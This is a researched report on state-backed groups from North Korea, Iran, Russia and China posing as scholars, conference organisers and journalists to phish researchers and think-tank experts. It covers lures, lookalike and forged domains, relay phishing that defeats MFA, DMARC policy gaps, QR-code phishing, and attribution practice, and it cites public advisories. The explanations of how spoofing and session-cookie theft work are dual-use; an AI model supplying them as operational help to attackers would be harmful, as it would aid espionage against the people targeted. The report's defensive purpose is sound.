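# Social engineering of researchers by state actors posing as academics and journalists

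## How a state-run impersonation of a colleague or reporter works

Social engineering is the manipulation of a person into doing something against their own interest, such as giving away a password. Intelligence services, and the hacking groups that work for them, use it on scientists, computer scientists and policy experts by writing to them as someone they would be glad to hear from, such as a fellow researcher, a conference organiser or a journalist. The identity the attacker presents is called a persona, and sending a deceptive message written for one person or a small group is called spear-phishing. Governments and security firms have documented such campaigns by North Korean, Iranian, Russian and Chinese groups. Attackers target researchers partly for what they know and partly for whom they know, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Targeted manipulation* points out, and researchers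 routinely collaborate online.

### One approach from start to finish

This illustrative case combines methods from several real campaigns. An economist at a public research institute has a staff page that lists her publications, her email address and a workshop where she spoke in May. In June she gets a message from a Gmail account in the name of a professor in her field. The sender says he is drafting a report on export controls for computer chips and asks whether she would comment on a section. The message has no link or attachment. She agrees, and after a few emails about the report's scope, he sends a link to the draft on what looks like a file-sharing site. When the site asks her to sign in, she enters her password and the code from her phone, and a document opens. The attacker now has access to her email. He reads it for the next two months, and in August he uses her real address to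 send one of her co-authors a draft to comment on.

Nearly every step also appears in *Russian FSB cyber actor Star Blizzard continues worldwide spear-phishing campaigns*, an advisory that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued in December 2023 with agencies from four allied countries. Star Blizzard, a Russian group, first uses social media and professional networking sites to look up a target's interests and real contacts. It then opens webmail accounts in the names of those contacts or of well-known people in the field. It prefers to write to personal addresses, possibly because an employer's security controls do not cover them. It corresponds with the target, sometimes for a long while, before sending a link.

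After the break-in, the group copies emails and attachments. It has also set up forwarding rules that keep sending it the victim's new mail even after a password change. It takes contact lists and mailing lists as well, and uses them to find its next targets.

The impersonator needs a pretext for writing, called a lure, that suits the persona. A reporter sends questions, an organiser a registration page, a recruiter a job description and a colleague a draft. Each gives the sender a natural reason to include a link or a file. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, Iranian groups alone have posed as *New York Times* and CNN reporters, company recruiters, the president of a Washington think tank and London scholars planning a conference. They also reuse personas. For a year from autumn 2022, they used one female persona to pose as a journalist asking about human rights in Iran,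 and during the same period they used it in an operation against people in the nuclear sector.

### What the attacker wants

Most approaches try to gain access to the target's account, usually email, because it holds years of correspondence and lets the attacker write to others under a name they trust. Attackers usually do this through credential phishing, which means stealing a login with a fake sign-in page.

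Access to a target's computer exposes files that never passed through email. *Crossed wires*, a report by the email security firm Proofpoint, describes attackers who sought both email passwords and access to computers. In June 2025 they wrote to more than 20 people at one American think tank, posing as Suzanne Maloney, an Iran scholar at the Brookings Institution, from a Gmail account that misspelled her first name. They then sent a link to a fake Microsoft login page with the target's details already filled in. When the target voiced suspicion, the attackers dropped the password request and offered a set of documents instead. One of the files installed commercial remote-administration software, which IT departments use to operate computers from a distance. The attackers then used it to install a second program of the same kind, for reasons Proofpoint could not establish.

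Some attackers ask directly for the document or software they want. The University of Michigan's *Threat Actors Targeting Researchers and Academics* warns staff of attempts to obtain sensitive software from the university's researchers. This method needs no fake login page because the victim sends the file. UT Austin's *When 'Hello from a Colleague' Is an Act of Espionage*, prompted by a similar case, recommends that staff report any unexpected request for sensitive material before answering it, even if the sender is familiar.

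Some impersonators also seek the target's own views. Since 2023 a North Korean group that Proofpoint labels TA427 has written to foreign policy experts to ask what they think about nuclear disarmament, sanctions and American policy towards South Korea, according to *The art of information gathering*, a Research Saturday podcast interview with one of the firm's researchers. Account protections do not help here, because an expert who sends a thoughtful reply gives the group the information it wants without revealing a password.

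### Four ways to borrow a name

The cheapest way to impersonate a real person is to open a free webmail account in their name. Anyone can open an account under any name, and real scholars also write from private accounts, so the address alone is little evidence of who sent a message.

A lookalike address takes slightly more effort because the attacker has to register a web domain that resembles a real organisation's and send mail from it. Otto (2026) reports in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* that TA419, a group that Proofpoint describes as China-aligned, registered domains resembling those of the Heritage Foundation and the World Economic Forum. Mail from a lookalike domain or a webmail account really does come from the address it shows, so it will pass automatic checks on the sender.

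An email with a forged sender domain shows the real organisation's address although it came from somewhere else. Whether it arrives depends largely on DMARC, a rule that tells receiving mail servers what the domain's owner wants done with such forgeries. In December 2023, TA427 began to exploit domains with loose DMARC rules. An ordinary reply to a forged email would go to the real person, so the attacker adds a separate reply address. The University of Michigan tells its staff to compare the two addresses. *What's in an ASP?* (Roncone and Shields, 2025), an analysis from Google's threat intelligence group, describes a 2025 Russian campaign that put false State Department addresses on the cc line of meeting invitations. These addresses made the meeting look official, and the attackers did not need to reply from them.

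Impersonation is hardest to recognise when it comes from a hijacked account, because the address, signature and earlier correspondence are all real. MITRE ATT&CK's *Social Engineering* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, notes that intruders use accounts taken from one organisation to deceive others. The surest check is to contact the supposed sender another way, such as by phone.

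Attackers combine these methods, sometimes inconsistently. In August 2025, the group that impersonated Maloney posed as Patrick Clawson of the Washington Institute. It wrote from an Outlook account, but the email signature still had the Gmail address from an earlier attempt.

### Why the first message gets past the filter

A mail filter checks for links to known bad sites, attachments that behave oddly, forged senders, and servers with a poor history. A harmless opener, a first message sent only to get a reply, has none of these. Roncone and Shields say of the State Department invitations that the initial email was "not directly malicious". The wording of such a message also gives a filter little to detect. MITRE ATT&CK suggests that defenders watch for display names that do not match the sender's address and for terms such as "wire transfer", which suits invoice fraud. A request for comments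 on a draft, sent from a webmail account whose name and address match, contains neither.

By the time a link arrives, the target is expecting it. Attackers send it only to people who have replied, so a security firm is less likely to obtain a copy and block the site. Otto describes TA419 also using a shortened link that passed through several websites before reaching the false login page. The exchange also lets attackers screen the people they write to. The person posing as Maloney, for example, insisted on confirming the target's identity before continuing.

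### How a login code ends up with the attacker

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code from a text message or an app, or a tap on a phone prompt. It stops a thief who has only the password. Relay phishing, also known as adversary-in-the-middle phishing, gets round it by placing the attacker's server between the victim and the real service during the login itself:

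1. The victim types a password on the false page, and the attacker's server passes it straight to the real service.
2. The real service accepts the password and asks for the second proof. The victim sees the usual prompt.
3. The victim enters the code, and the attacker's server forwards it within seconds, while it is still valid.
4. The real service completes the login and issues a session cookie, of which the attacker keeps a copy.

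A session cookie is a small file that NCSC-NZ, New Zealand's cyber security agency, compares to a key to a website. The browser sends it with every request so that the user doesn't have to type the password again. Anyone else who has the cookie can also enter the account without the password.

The relay works because a one-time code proves only that somebody has the phone at that moment. The code does not record which website the person was looking at, so the real service cannot tell whether it was typed on its own page or passed through an attacker's server. Phone prompts fail too. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, which analyzes one such operation against corporate accounts, explains that the attackers collect the cookie after the check has succeeded, whatever form the check took. Security keys and passkeys resist the relay because they work only with the genuine site.

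Ordinary MFA is still useful. The NCSC recommends it in the same advisory that describes Star Blizzard stealing session cookies, because many attackers still have only a password. Criminals use the relay too. Microsoft's *From cookie theft to BEC* (2022) traced one financial fraud campaign that had tried to compromise more than 10,000 organisations since September 2021. Star Blizzard and TA419 both used openly available tools, so the tool alone is weak evidence of who used it.

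### How investigators name a group and assign blame

Attribution, the judgement of who is behind a campaign, takes time. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has published its procedure. Analysts first group events that share a feature, such as a domain, a malicious file or a type of victim, into an "activity cluster". They don't need a suspect at this stage. They promote the cluster to a temporary group once they are confident that a single actor is responsible, which normally takes at least six months of observation. A permanent name requires high confidence and strong evidence from several reliable sources. Throughout, analysts study server records, malware code, working habits and mistakes such as a developer's nickname left in a file. They also consider whether someone planted the clues to incriminate another group.

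Leaked documents occasionally provide better evidence of who is behind an operation. DomainTools' *APT35 Internal Leak of Hacking Campaigns* drew on leaked papers that included supervisors' comments, daily results and operators' office attendance logs, and attributed the work to the intelligence organisation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Governments can also use secret intelligence, though outsiders cannot then check their reasoning. Governments too may take time to reach a firm attribution. Britain and its allies published an advisory on the group now called Star Blizzard in January 2023, but did not firmly attribute its campaign to Centre 18 of the FSB, Russia's security service, until that December, Computer Weekly reported.

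Each security firm names hacking groups from the activity it observes, and no two firms see the same mail and networks. CrowdStrike lists four names for one Russian group: Cozy Bear, APT29, UNC2452 and Midnight Blizzard. Some labels are provisional. According to Infosecurity Europe, Mandiant uses "UNC" and a number for a cluster of activity it has not yet tied to an established group. By June 2025 CrowdStrike and Microsoft had matched their names for more than 80 actors, but Sophos' *Threat Intelligence Executive Report* (2025) cautions that one-to-one matches are hard to maintain, because groups cooperate and change their methods, and each firm's view of them shifts. The label Charming Kitten, for an Iranian group tied to the Revolutionary Guard, therefore overlaps largely with TA453, APT42 and Mint Sandstorm but is not an exact synonym for any of them. The same is true of Kimsuky, a North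 Korean intelligence-gathering group, and the labels APT43 and Emerald Sleet. *Call Them What They Are*, published in Just Security, argues that the code names obscure who is responsible and glamorize attackers.

Shared methods also make it harder to tell which group is behind an impersonation. The January 2023 advisory, which Wired-Gov reproduced, covered a Russian group and an Iranian one that both impersonated contacts from webmail accounts, registered lookalike domains and preferred to write to targets' personal addresses. Similar targets are not enough to identify a group either. Citizen Lab's *Rivers of Phish* (2024) found two groups pursuing similar communities in Russia's interest and judged them to be distinct.

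The false Maloney campaign shows how difficult attribution can be. Its opening conversation resembled Charming Kitten's work, its health-themed domains resembled those of a second Iranian group, and its remote-administration software pointed to a third. Proofpoint gave the campaign its own temporary name and offered five possible explanations: a common supplier of servers or malware, staff moving between groups, operators who know each other and swap techniques, several contractors working on one job, or cooperation between Iranian agencies. It declined to attribute the campaign to any of the three groups with high confidence.

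In Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, which adapts the US intelligence community's scale, "high confidence" means consistent, good-quality reporting from multiple sources, with few gaps and little sign of deception, though the judgement may still be wrong. "Low confidence" means that the information is fragmentary, poorly corroborated or of doubtful reliability. Confidence grades the evidence, while words such as "likely" grade the probability of the claim. On the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's scale, "likely" means 60 to 74 per cent and "almost certainly" means 90 to 99. US intelligence rules forbid analysts to combine the two kinds of statement in one sentence. Neither kind of statement corresponds to a court's standard of proof, as Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* notes.

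Security firms are less strict in their wording, so their claims need careful reading. Roncone and Shields call the group behind the State Department invitations a "likely" Russian state-sponsored actor and link it to APT29 with low confidence. A reader can reasonably accept the first claim and treat the second as very tentative. The word "aligned" also needs care. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) calls TA419 China-aligned, but the firm did not directly link the group's activity to the Chinese government.

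## North Korea's Kimsuky: fake interviews, paid papers and conference invitations

Kimsuky works for the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main military intelligence organisation, and has been active since at least 2012. American agencies place it under the bureau's 63rd Research Center. In 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned it as a government-controlled espionage group, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026).

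Kimsuky collects documents and opinions on security around the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy and sanctions. *North Korean Advanced Persistent Threat Focus* (2020), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and Cyber Command, lists Kimsuky's targets as individual experts, think tanks and South Korean government bodies. It gathered most of its information in South Korea, Japan and the United States. The agencies saw no sign that Kimsuky had destroyed any computer it entered, and inferred that it wanted information rather than disruption.

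South Korean police blamed North Korea for emails sent to at least 892 South Korean foreign policy experts from April 2022 onwards, according to the South China Morning Post's *North Korea hacked almost 900 South Korean foreign policy experts, sought ransom*. Some of the emails appeared to come from the Korean National Diplomatic Academy. Another looked so much like it came from the office of the lawmaker Thae Yong-ho that Thae asked an aide about it. *North Korean hackers believed to be behind phishing scheme targeting security experts* reports that about 49 people, mostly academics, entered their email logins on a fake page. None of them worked for a state institution.

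### The Skype interview that never took place

The October 2020 advisory describes how Kimsuky posed as South Korean reporters. The first email invited the expert to be a guest on a television programme in Seoul and discuss relations between the two Koreas and the negotiations over the North's nuclear weapons. Its subject line mentioned a Skype interview for the programme. Neither this email nor the next few, about arranging a date, contained anything malicious.

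Once the expert had agreed, the supposed reporter sent a document as an attachment or a Google Drive link. An expert preparing for a television interview was unlikely to be surprised by this. The document usually contained malware that sent details of the computer to the attackers and then waited for instructions. Shortly before the interview was due, Kimsuky wrote again to cancel it. CISA and its partners give no reason for the cancellation, but without it the expert would probably have contacted the broadcaster when no call came.

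The advisory also describes how the group, once inside a victim's computer or account, recorded keystrokes and set up rules that forwarded incoming mail. When the user opened a document in Hangul, a word processor popular in South Korea, one program emailed a copy to the attackers and then let the document open as usual.

In 2018 Kimsuky also used a malicious Chrome extension that stole passwords and cookies. The group's email led to a page with a PDF that the visitor could not read, and the page then sent the visitor to Google's official extension store, which offered the extension. It had a five-star rating, but the written reviews were either negative or about other extensions. The attackers had probably posted the reviews from hijacked accounts.

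In 2020 the agencies ranked malicious attachments as Kimsuky's most common method and said the group had also tried sending harmless first emails. By June 2023 American and South Korean agencies were reporting that the first email usually had no link or attachment.

### Fourteen emails from the 2023 advisory

The FBI's *North Korea Using Social Engineering to Enable Hacking of Think Tanks* (2023), written with the State Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and three South Korean agencies, reprints 14 of the group's emails with the names removed. It lists six main lures: questions about foreign policy, a survey, an interview, a document to review, a request for a résumé, and an offer to pay for a research paper.

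In the survey email, the sender poses as a scholar from a real South Korean think tank, asks for the recipient's views on North Korea's nuclear weapons and offers 300,000 won. Anyone who accepts gets a payment form that asks for an ID number, bank details and a signature, along with copies of a bankbook and an identity card. The form is also malicious, so the expert could lose control of the computer as well as personal documents.

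The paid paper is a 1,200-word article on North Korea's latest missile launches, for a fee of about $480. The email suggests three questions to cover:

- whether the North would hold a nuclear test soon after China's Communist Party congress
- whether a quieter response to its aggression might be better
- whether Japan would raise its defence budget

Another of the 14 emails repeats the same three questions word for word, but its sender poses as a journalist at an American news organisation and asks for answers within five days. The operators evidently decided what they wanted to know first and then chose a persona to ask it.

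Other emails use flattery or inside knowledge. In one, the sender poses as a think tank's deputy director, admits that his article is outside his expertise, and says he agreed with every sentence of the recipient's last piece. When the recipient offers to help, he sends a password-protected file. He says the password is a precaution against hackers, but it actually stops antivirus software from reading the contents. In another email, the sender poses as an aide to a member of South Korea's National Assembly and thanks the recipient for attending a seminar the day before, then asks for a summary of the recipient's remarks and a completed form for the speaking fee. The FBI says Kimsuky can learn of such events from email it has already stolen.

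Kimsuky sometimes uses two personas in the same conversation. One poses as a research student and writes the messages while the other, a professor, is copied in, or a second person follows up on the first one's request. This draws attention away from whoever made contact. Some victims received a thank-you note after the group had stolen their logins and infected their computers.

The cruder emails rely on fear. In one, a supposed investigator says someone used the recipient's account to publish a video in breach of South Korea's National Security Law. He asks the recipient to run a program, reply within 24 hours and then delete the email, which would remove the evidence.

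The agencies' warning signs vary in value. These deserve the most attention:

- An official message comes from a webmail account, or from a domain that differs from the organisation's real one.
- A link or file arrives only after a harmless exchange, perhaps from a new address.
- A document asks the reader to "enable macros", which means allowing small programs inside it to run.

Awkward English is a weaker sign, since many genuine scholars write in a second language. The list also includes a reminder after two or three days, but real journalists send those too. Some of the emails use expressions found only in the North, which gives Korean speakers another clue.

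The agencies recommend looking up a doubtful sender's contact details independently and arranging a phone or video call. In 2023 they wrote that North Korean operators avoided such calls. Proposing one was therefore an easy way to test a sender, but that observation is more than three years old.

### Asking for an opinion and nothing else

In October 2022, Daniel DePetris, an American foreign affairs analyst, received an email asking him to write about North Korea. The sender posed as Jenny Town, the director of 38 North, a publication about the country. Security researchers told Reuters that the sender was a suspected North Korean spy. VOA Learning English, which retold the story, says the sender seemed to want DePetris's thoughts rather than access to his computer.

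Security firms soon saw this regularly. Proofpoint's *From Social Engineering to DMARC Abuse* covers the campaigns of TA427, the firm's label for Kimsuky, between January 2023 and March 2024. The group wrote to experts under the names of people the experts knew in the field, and kept some conversations going for weeks or months. It asked for comments by email or for a whole paper. It sent malware or a false login page only after exchanging several messages, and rarely sent either in the traffic Proofpoint could see.

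Mail filters and MFA cannot prevent this, because the expert sends the answer herself from her own account. Her employer has no break-in to find, and she may never learn who read her answer. Published cases therefore probably understate how often this happens.

Kimsuky can learn more by questioning policy experts than by reading their published work, because it can choose the questions, press for more detail and perhaps get the answers before anyone else. One of its emails asked whether the recipient expected North Korea to resume missile tests after the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics, and how Washington would react if Pyongyang offered talks. The answers could help the North Korean government plan its next move by indicating what the other side expects.

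Proofpoint believes that the answers inform North Korea's negotiating tactics, and the FBI calls them "probably of high value" to the regime. Both judgements rest on what Kimsuky asks and whom it approaches, since no public evidence connects a particular reply to a North Korean decision. Experts have reason to be cautious even without such evidence, because the group also learns from a friendly exchange how they write and whom they work with, which helps it impersonate them later. The agencies warn that some experts dismiss the threat because they don't regard their work as sensitive.

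In February 2024, Proofpoint first saw Kimsuky use web beacons, invisible images that a mail program fetches from the attacker's server when the reader opens the message. Even if the reader never replies, the request shows the attacker that the email address is in use, when the reader opened the message, and the reader's IP address and software.

### How a forged invitation passed two checks and failed a third

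Kimsuky also learned to send emails that showed a real organisation's address as the sender's. The FBI's *North Korean Actors Exploit Weak DMARC Security Policies to Mask Spearphishing Efforts* (May 2024), issued with the State Department and the NSA, includes two such emails and their headers, the technical lines that record how a message travelled.

An email has two sender addresses. The reader sees the "From" address, while mail servers use the envelope address for purposes such as returning undeliverable mail. The basic email system lets a sender put any address in the "From" line, even if it doesn't match the envelope address. The 2023 advisory includes a screenshot of a program that Kimsuky used to produce its emails, with boxes for entering the sender's name and address.

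Three checks try to make up for this:

- **SPF (Sender Policy Framework)** uses a list of servers that a domain's owner has approved. The receiving server looks up the domain in the envelope address and checks whether the message came from a server on its list.
- **DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail)** uses a digital signature. The sending domain signs the message, and the receiving server verifies the signature with a key that the domain has published.
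- **DMARC** compares those results with the address the reader sees. A message passes only if it has passed SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line, as the email security company Suped explains. If it fails, the receiving server looks up what the owner of the "From" domain wants done with it.

The first email in the advisory reached an expert's mail server on New Year's Day 2024. It appeared to come from a member of staff at a real think tank and invited the expert to give a keynote address at a private workshop on American policy towards North Korea, with travel costs and a $500 fee. Kimsuky had sent it through a university's mail system, to which the agencies infer it had gained access. The receiving server handled it as follows:

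1. The envelope address belonged to the university, and the message came from a server that the university had approved. SPF passed.
2. The message had a valid signature from the university. DKIM passed.
3. The "From" address belonged to the think tank, which matched neither result. DMARC failed.
4. The server looked up the think tank's DMARC policy, found "none", and delivered the message.

SPF and DKIM had worked correctly, since the message really had come through the university. Only DMARC tests whether the university had any business sending mail in the think tank's name. The invitation would have fared differently under a stricter policy:

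| The think tank's policy | What it asks of the receiving server | What happens to the forged invitation |
|---|---|---|
| none | Take no action when DMARC fails | It arrives in the inbox, as it did here |
| quarantine | Treat the message as probable spam | It goes to the spam folder or is held back |
| reject | Block the message | The expert never sees it |

The policy is a request, so the receiving server can still handle the email differently. The organisation being impersonated sets the policy, so the invited expert could not change the think tank's setting, even though the risk falls on whoever receives the email. The agencies asked organisations to change their policy to "quarantine" or "reject", and to request reports showing who sends mail in their name.

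Kimsuky set a separate reply address in the New Year's invitation so that it would receive the answers. In the second email, from November 2023, it used the name and address of a real journalist whose news organisation had no DMARC policy, and asked for a brief interview about North Korea. In a postscript, the supposed journalist said that his work account would soon be blocked for a while and that he would be reading replies on his personal one, which gave a recipient who noticed the unfamiliar address a reason for it.

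### What DMARC cannot stop

DMARC protects only the exact domain in the "From" line. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published a new version of DMARC, *RFC 9989*, in May 2026. *RFC 9989* states that DMARC does not address lookalike domains or misuse of the display name, the name that mail programs show beside the address.

An attacker who registers a lookalike domain can publish a correct SPF list and DKIM key for it, and even a DMARC policy of "reject". Mail from that domain then passes all three checks. Proofpoint found a domain that imitated the specialist publication NK News by replacing the w with two v's. Mail sent from webmail or hijacked accounts also passes.

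Kimsuky was already using lookalike domains and webmail alongside forged addresses, so it would still have had other options if one think tank had adopted a stricter DMARC policy. The FBI and its partners had conceded in 2023 that DMARC and DKIM might do little directly against most of the approaches they described. A "reject" policy is still worth having because it removes the one kind of false address that a careful reader cannot detect in the "From" line, and pushes the attacker towards addresses that are visibly wrong.

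### QR codes and other approaches in 2025

In May 2025, Kimsuky posed as a foreign adviser and emailed the head of a think tank to ask for views on recent events on the Korean Peninsula. The email contained a QR code that supposedly opened a questionnaire. The FBI describes this case and three others in *North Korean Kimsuky Actors Leverage Malicious QR Codes in Spearphishing Campaigns* (January 2026), an alert addressed to think tanks, academics and other experts with a connection to North Korea.

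In another case that month, someone posing as an embassy employee asked a senior fellow about human rights in North Korea and sent a code for a "secure drive". A third email came from someone posing as a think tank employee. In June, the group invited people at a strategic advisory firm to a conference that did not exist. The code in the invitation led to a registration page, where a button opened a fake Google login.

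A QR code puts the web address inside a picture, where a filter that checks written links may miss it. The target also has to use a phone, which the employer often does not monitor. According to the FBI, the linked sites record details of the phone and then show a login page designed for its screen. The attackers frequently steal the session cookie, which gets them past MFA as in relay phishing, and write to new targets from the victim's mailbox.

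The FBI describes that sequence for QR phishing in general. Of the four Kimsuky cases, it identifies a false login page only in the June one, and it does not report that anyone entered a password. The alert is therefore good evidence of whom the group pursued and how, but not of how often it succeeded. The FBI's advice includes checking with the sender through another channel before scanning a QR code, and using phishing-resistant logins.

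Genians, a South Korean security company that has followed Kimsuky for years, traced a campaign by the group in March and April 2025 that used Facebook and Telegram as well as email. The attackers used two Facebook accounts to look for targets.

That July the group emailed a military-related organisation a fake image of a South Korean military identity card. Genians' *AI-Driven Deepfake-Based Military ID Forgery APT Campaign* (2025) says the attackers had made such images with ChatGPT and used the issuing of ID cards as a pretext. The image made the pretext more believable, but the attack itself relied on a malicious file.

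Attribution is less certain for another 2025 campaign, in which the senders posed as diplomats and wrote in Korean, English, Persian, Arabic, French and Russian. The security company Trellix attributed it to Kimsuky because of shared servers and methods, but The Hacker News (2025) also reports signs of operators based in China. Either a North Korean team working from China or some form of cooperation would fit both findings.

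### Stolen mail and language models in 2026

Kimsuky still works hard to steal correspondence. Enki White Hat's *Inside Kimsuky's Abuse of Legitimate Remote Control Tools Across Northeast Asia*, published in August 2026 by a South Korean security company, describes campaigns against South Korean and Japanese targets in the first half of that year. The attackers emailed links to files on Microsoft's OneDrive. Opening a file ran a program that copied mail from Outlook and Thunderbird and recorded keystrokes. The attackers also installed ordinary remote-control software, which antivirus programs tend to accept, and a Chrome extension that collected Gmail messages. The extension's code contained Korean comments and emoji throughout, which Enki took as a sign that the group had used generative AI to write it.

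Kimsuky needs a way to read the large volume of mail it steals. In August 2026 Genians reported on months of logs from servers that the group used to control infected computers. The operators had installed three programs for running language models locally, which keeps documents away from outside AI companies. One of the programs had a database that lets a model search a chosen collection of documents and answer questions about it. The operators had also saved speech-to-text software and a Korean guide to using it, which would help with recorded calls and meetings.

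The logs do not show which documents went into the database. Genians found no sign that Kimsuky had trained its own models, and judged that the group was still learning how to build existing ones into its operations.

The same research found that Kimsuky had changed how it makes decoys, the harmless documents that open on screen while malware runs in the background. It used to recycle documents stolen from earlier victims, but since the start of 2026 it has repeatedly used ones written by AI. Two of these came from files created about two weeks apart, one at 5:00:04 a.m. and the other at 5:00:44 a.m., which suggests an automated process.

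The decoys that Genians analysed most closely concerned cryptocurrency, investment and game development, so they are not direct evidence of AI-written approaches to scholars. But their polished language makes clumsy English, one of the warning signs from 2023, less reliable.

### Ukrainian experts and a conference in Seoul

In August 2026 Kimsuky emailed a Ukrainian security expert an invitation to speak at a cybersecurity conference in Seoul. The conference was real, the details were correct, and the invitation offered to cover travel and accommodation. The email had no link or attachment and only encouraged the expert to reply. *North Korean hackers target Ukrainian experts for possible intelligence on Russia's war* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports the case, drawing on research by Genians.

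In a second case the group posed as a European policy researcher and asked for comments on a report about Russia's military ties with North Korea. Once the target answered, the supposed researcher sent a link to an archive that looked like research material but contained malware. The attackers also used fake installers for the video-call program Zoom, which someone preparing for an online meeting with a new colleague might well install.

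Genians' *Kimsuky's Operation GitPower Targeting Ukraine Behind the Front Lines of Russia's War* lists experts in diplomacy, security and international policy among the targets, and describes persistent attacks on figures in Ukrainian civil society. North Korea has sent troops to fight for Russia since 2024. Genians suggests that Pyongyang may want to know how many of these troops have died, what North Korean prisoners of war are telling their captors, and what Ukraine and South Korea are discussing. Ukraine transferred two North Korean prisoners of war to South Korea in September 2026.

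The company offers this only as a possible motive, although the subjects of the emails fit it. Proofpoint had reached a similar view in May 2025 about a North Korean group it calls TA406, which was writing to Ukrainian government agencies. It thought the group wanted political assessments of the war, whereas Russian hackers usually look for information useful on the battlefield.

Japanese-language documents on the servers behind the 2026 campaign suggest that Kimsuky may have been preparing to approach Japanese speakers next. Most of the attacks on Ukrainians that Genians observed failed.

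## Iranian groups posing as scholars and security analysts

Charming Kitten, an Iranian group with a long record of writing to academics, usually wants access to their email accounts, whereas Kimsuky can often get what it needs from a written opinion. Security firms link Charming Kitten to the intelligence organisation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that gathers intelligence separately from Iran's Ministry of Intelligence.

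According to Proofpoint's *Operation SpoofedScholars*, that organisation's duties include foiling political subversion and helping to arrest Iranians with dual nationality. If a scholar writes to diplomats, dissidents or colleagues in Iran, the organisation may therefore be as interested in her contacts as in her views.

### An invented conference in London

In early 2021, Charming Kitten emailed specialists on the Middle East from a Gmail account it had opened in the name of Hanns Bjoern Kendel, a senior teaching and research fellow at the School of Oriental and African Studies (SOAS), part of the University of London. The emails invited them to an online conference called "The US Security Challenges in the Middle East", which the group had made up.

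The pandemic had moved academic events online, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security later judged that this was probably giving Iranian groups more opportunities. A login request on the registration page for an online event seldom arouses suspicion.

In one exchange described by Proofpoint, the attackers, posing as Kendel, first tried to get the target on the phone to discuss the invitation. The target hedged and insisted on a written proposal, so the attackers supplied some specifics. After a few more messages confirmed the target's interest, they sent a full invitation and then pressed for a video call.

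The target was sensibly cautious, but the group could also have faked paperwork for the conference it had invented. Calling SOAS on a number from the school's own website would have tested whether the sender was Kendel.

The attackers kept trying to speak to people in real time. Proofpoint thought they might want mobile numbers to send malware or more phishing messages to the phones. A call also leaves nothing in writing for the target to show a colleague. The BBC's *Iranian hackers posed as British-based academic* describes the offer to talk as unusual and a sign of the attackers' confidence in their English and acting, although it is unclear whether any conversation took place.

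Proposing a call, a useful test of North Korean operators in 2023, would therefore have proved nothing about the supposed Kendel.

### The login page on the radio station's site

Once a target had agreed a time to register, the attackers sent a personal link to the website of SOAS Radio, an online radio station and production company based at the school. Charming Kitten had broken into the site and added a "Webinar Control Panel", while the other pages still carried the station's real content.

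The false panel offered nine ways to sign in, among them Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and the Russian service mail.ru. Each button opened a small window that asked for a password. Three of the windows already had the target's email address filled in.

Until then the group had hosted its fake login pages on domains it had registered itself. A careful reader can sometimes spot a lookalike address, but the radio station's address was real and matched the institution where the sender claimed to work. The Gmail account was a better clue, though still a weak one.

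The attackers also insisted that targets log in while the attackers were online. Proofpoint infers that they planned to try each password by hand immediately. Being online would also have let them ask for a one-time code and use it before it expired, but Proofpoint does not report that they did so.

SOAS (2021) responded that the station's website was separate from its official site and academic domains, that the attackers had obtained no personal information from the school, and that its staff were not at fault. It said it had fixed and reported the breach earlier that year and had since improved the protection of "these sort of peripheral systems". The attackers needed a web address with the school's name in it, not the school's data. Most universities have many such addresses, for student societies, old conferences and finished projects, and the central IT department may not look after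 all of them.

Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targeted organisations, mostly in the United States and Britain, though Charming Kitten approached several people at some of them. The targets were senior think tank staff, professors, and journalists who covered the Middle East, and the group had pursued most of them before. At least one also received a phishing email at a personal address from a sender who did not pose as Kendel.

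The group later began sending the registration link much sooner, without the long conversation first. After some months, the attackers used the name of a second SOAS academic, Tolga Sinmazdemir, to ask for contributions to another conference. In mid-May they posed as Kendel again, using a new Gmail account, to recruit for a webinar. Proofpoint worked with the authorities to notify victims but did not say how many there were.

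Proofpoint attributed the emails to Charming Kitten because the methods and targets resembled those of the group's earlier campaigns. It had "high confidence" that the group works in support of the Revolutionary Guard, but could not independently confirm that the group belongs to the Guard. The BBC merged these two judgements into a stronger one when it reported that Proofpoint had high confidence the Guard was responsible for the campaign.

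### Between London and Washington

Iranian groups kept using conference invitations after Proofpoint exposed the SOAS campaign. In a case described by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, they sent WhatsApp messages to Human Rights Watch staff, journalists and activists, claiming to represent a think tank in Lebanon. They used the name of someone who had once worked there and copied the layout of its earlier invitations. Looking up the sender or comparing the message with an old invitation could therefore have reassured a recipient.

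Check Point Research's *Iranian Spear-Phishing Operation Targets Former Israeli and US High-Ranking Officials* (2022) found that other attackers took over some victims' inboxes and continued existing conversations instead of inventing a persona. Their targets included research fellows as well as former officials and senior military figures.

### "Suzzane Maloney" wants proof of identity

In June 2025, someone impersonating Suzanne Maloney emailed more than 20 people at an American think tank. These emails were clumsier. For example, they misspelled her first name as "Suzzane".

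The choice of recipients was also odd. Specialists in particular regions, national defence, advanced technology, economic security and global health all received the same invitation to collaborate on a project about coming social reform in Iran. Proofpoint notes that Charming Kitten normally writes to Middle East specialists and does not approach so many people in one organisation. A health researcher had little reason to expect such an offer from an Iran scholar, and colleagues could have discovered that they had received the same email.

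When one recipient replied, the sender posing as Maloney demanded proof of identity, a precaution Proofpoint had not seen Charming Kitten take. The demand may have put the target on the defensive and made them less likely to ask the sender for the same proof.

The persona then proposed a meeting time in Israel's time zone, although the target was in the United States. Next, it sent a link to documents for the meeting. The link's text showed an address at OnlyOffice, an online document service, with Maloney's name misspelled again. The link actually led to an unrelated health-themed domain, which forwarded the reader to a second domain and the false Microsoft login. On a computer, holding the pointer over a link before clicking usually reveals such a mismatch.

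The attackers answered the target's objection by replacing the password request with four files at the same link. One file gave them control of the computer, which was more dangerous than the mailbox access they would have gained from a stolen password. The other three appear to have been decoys.

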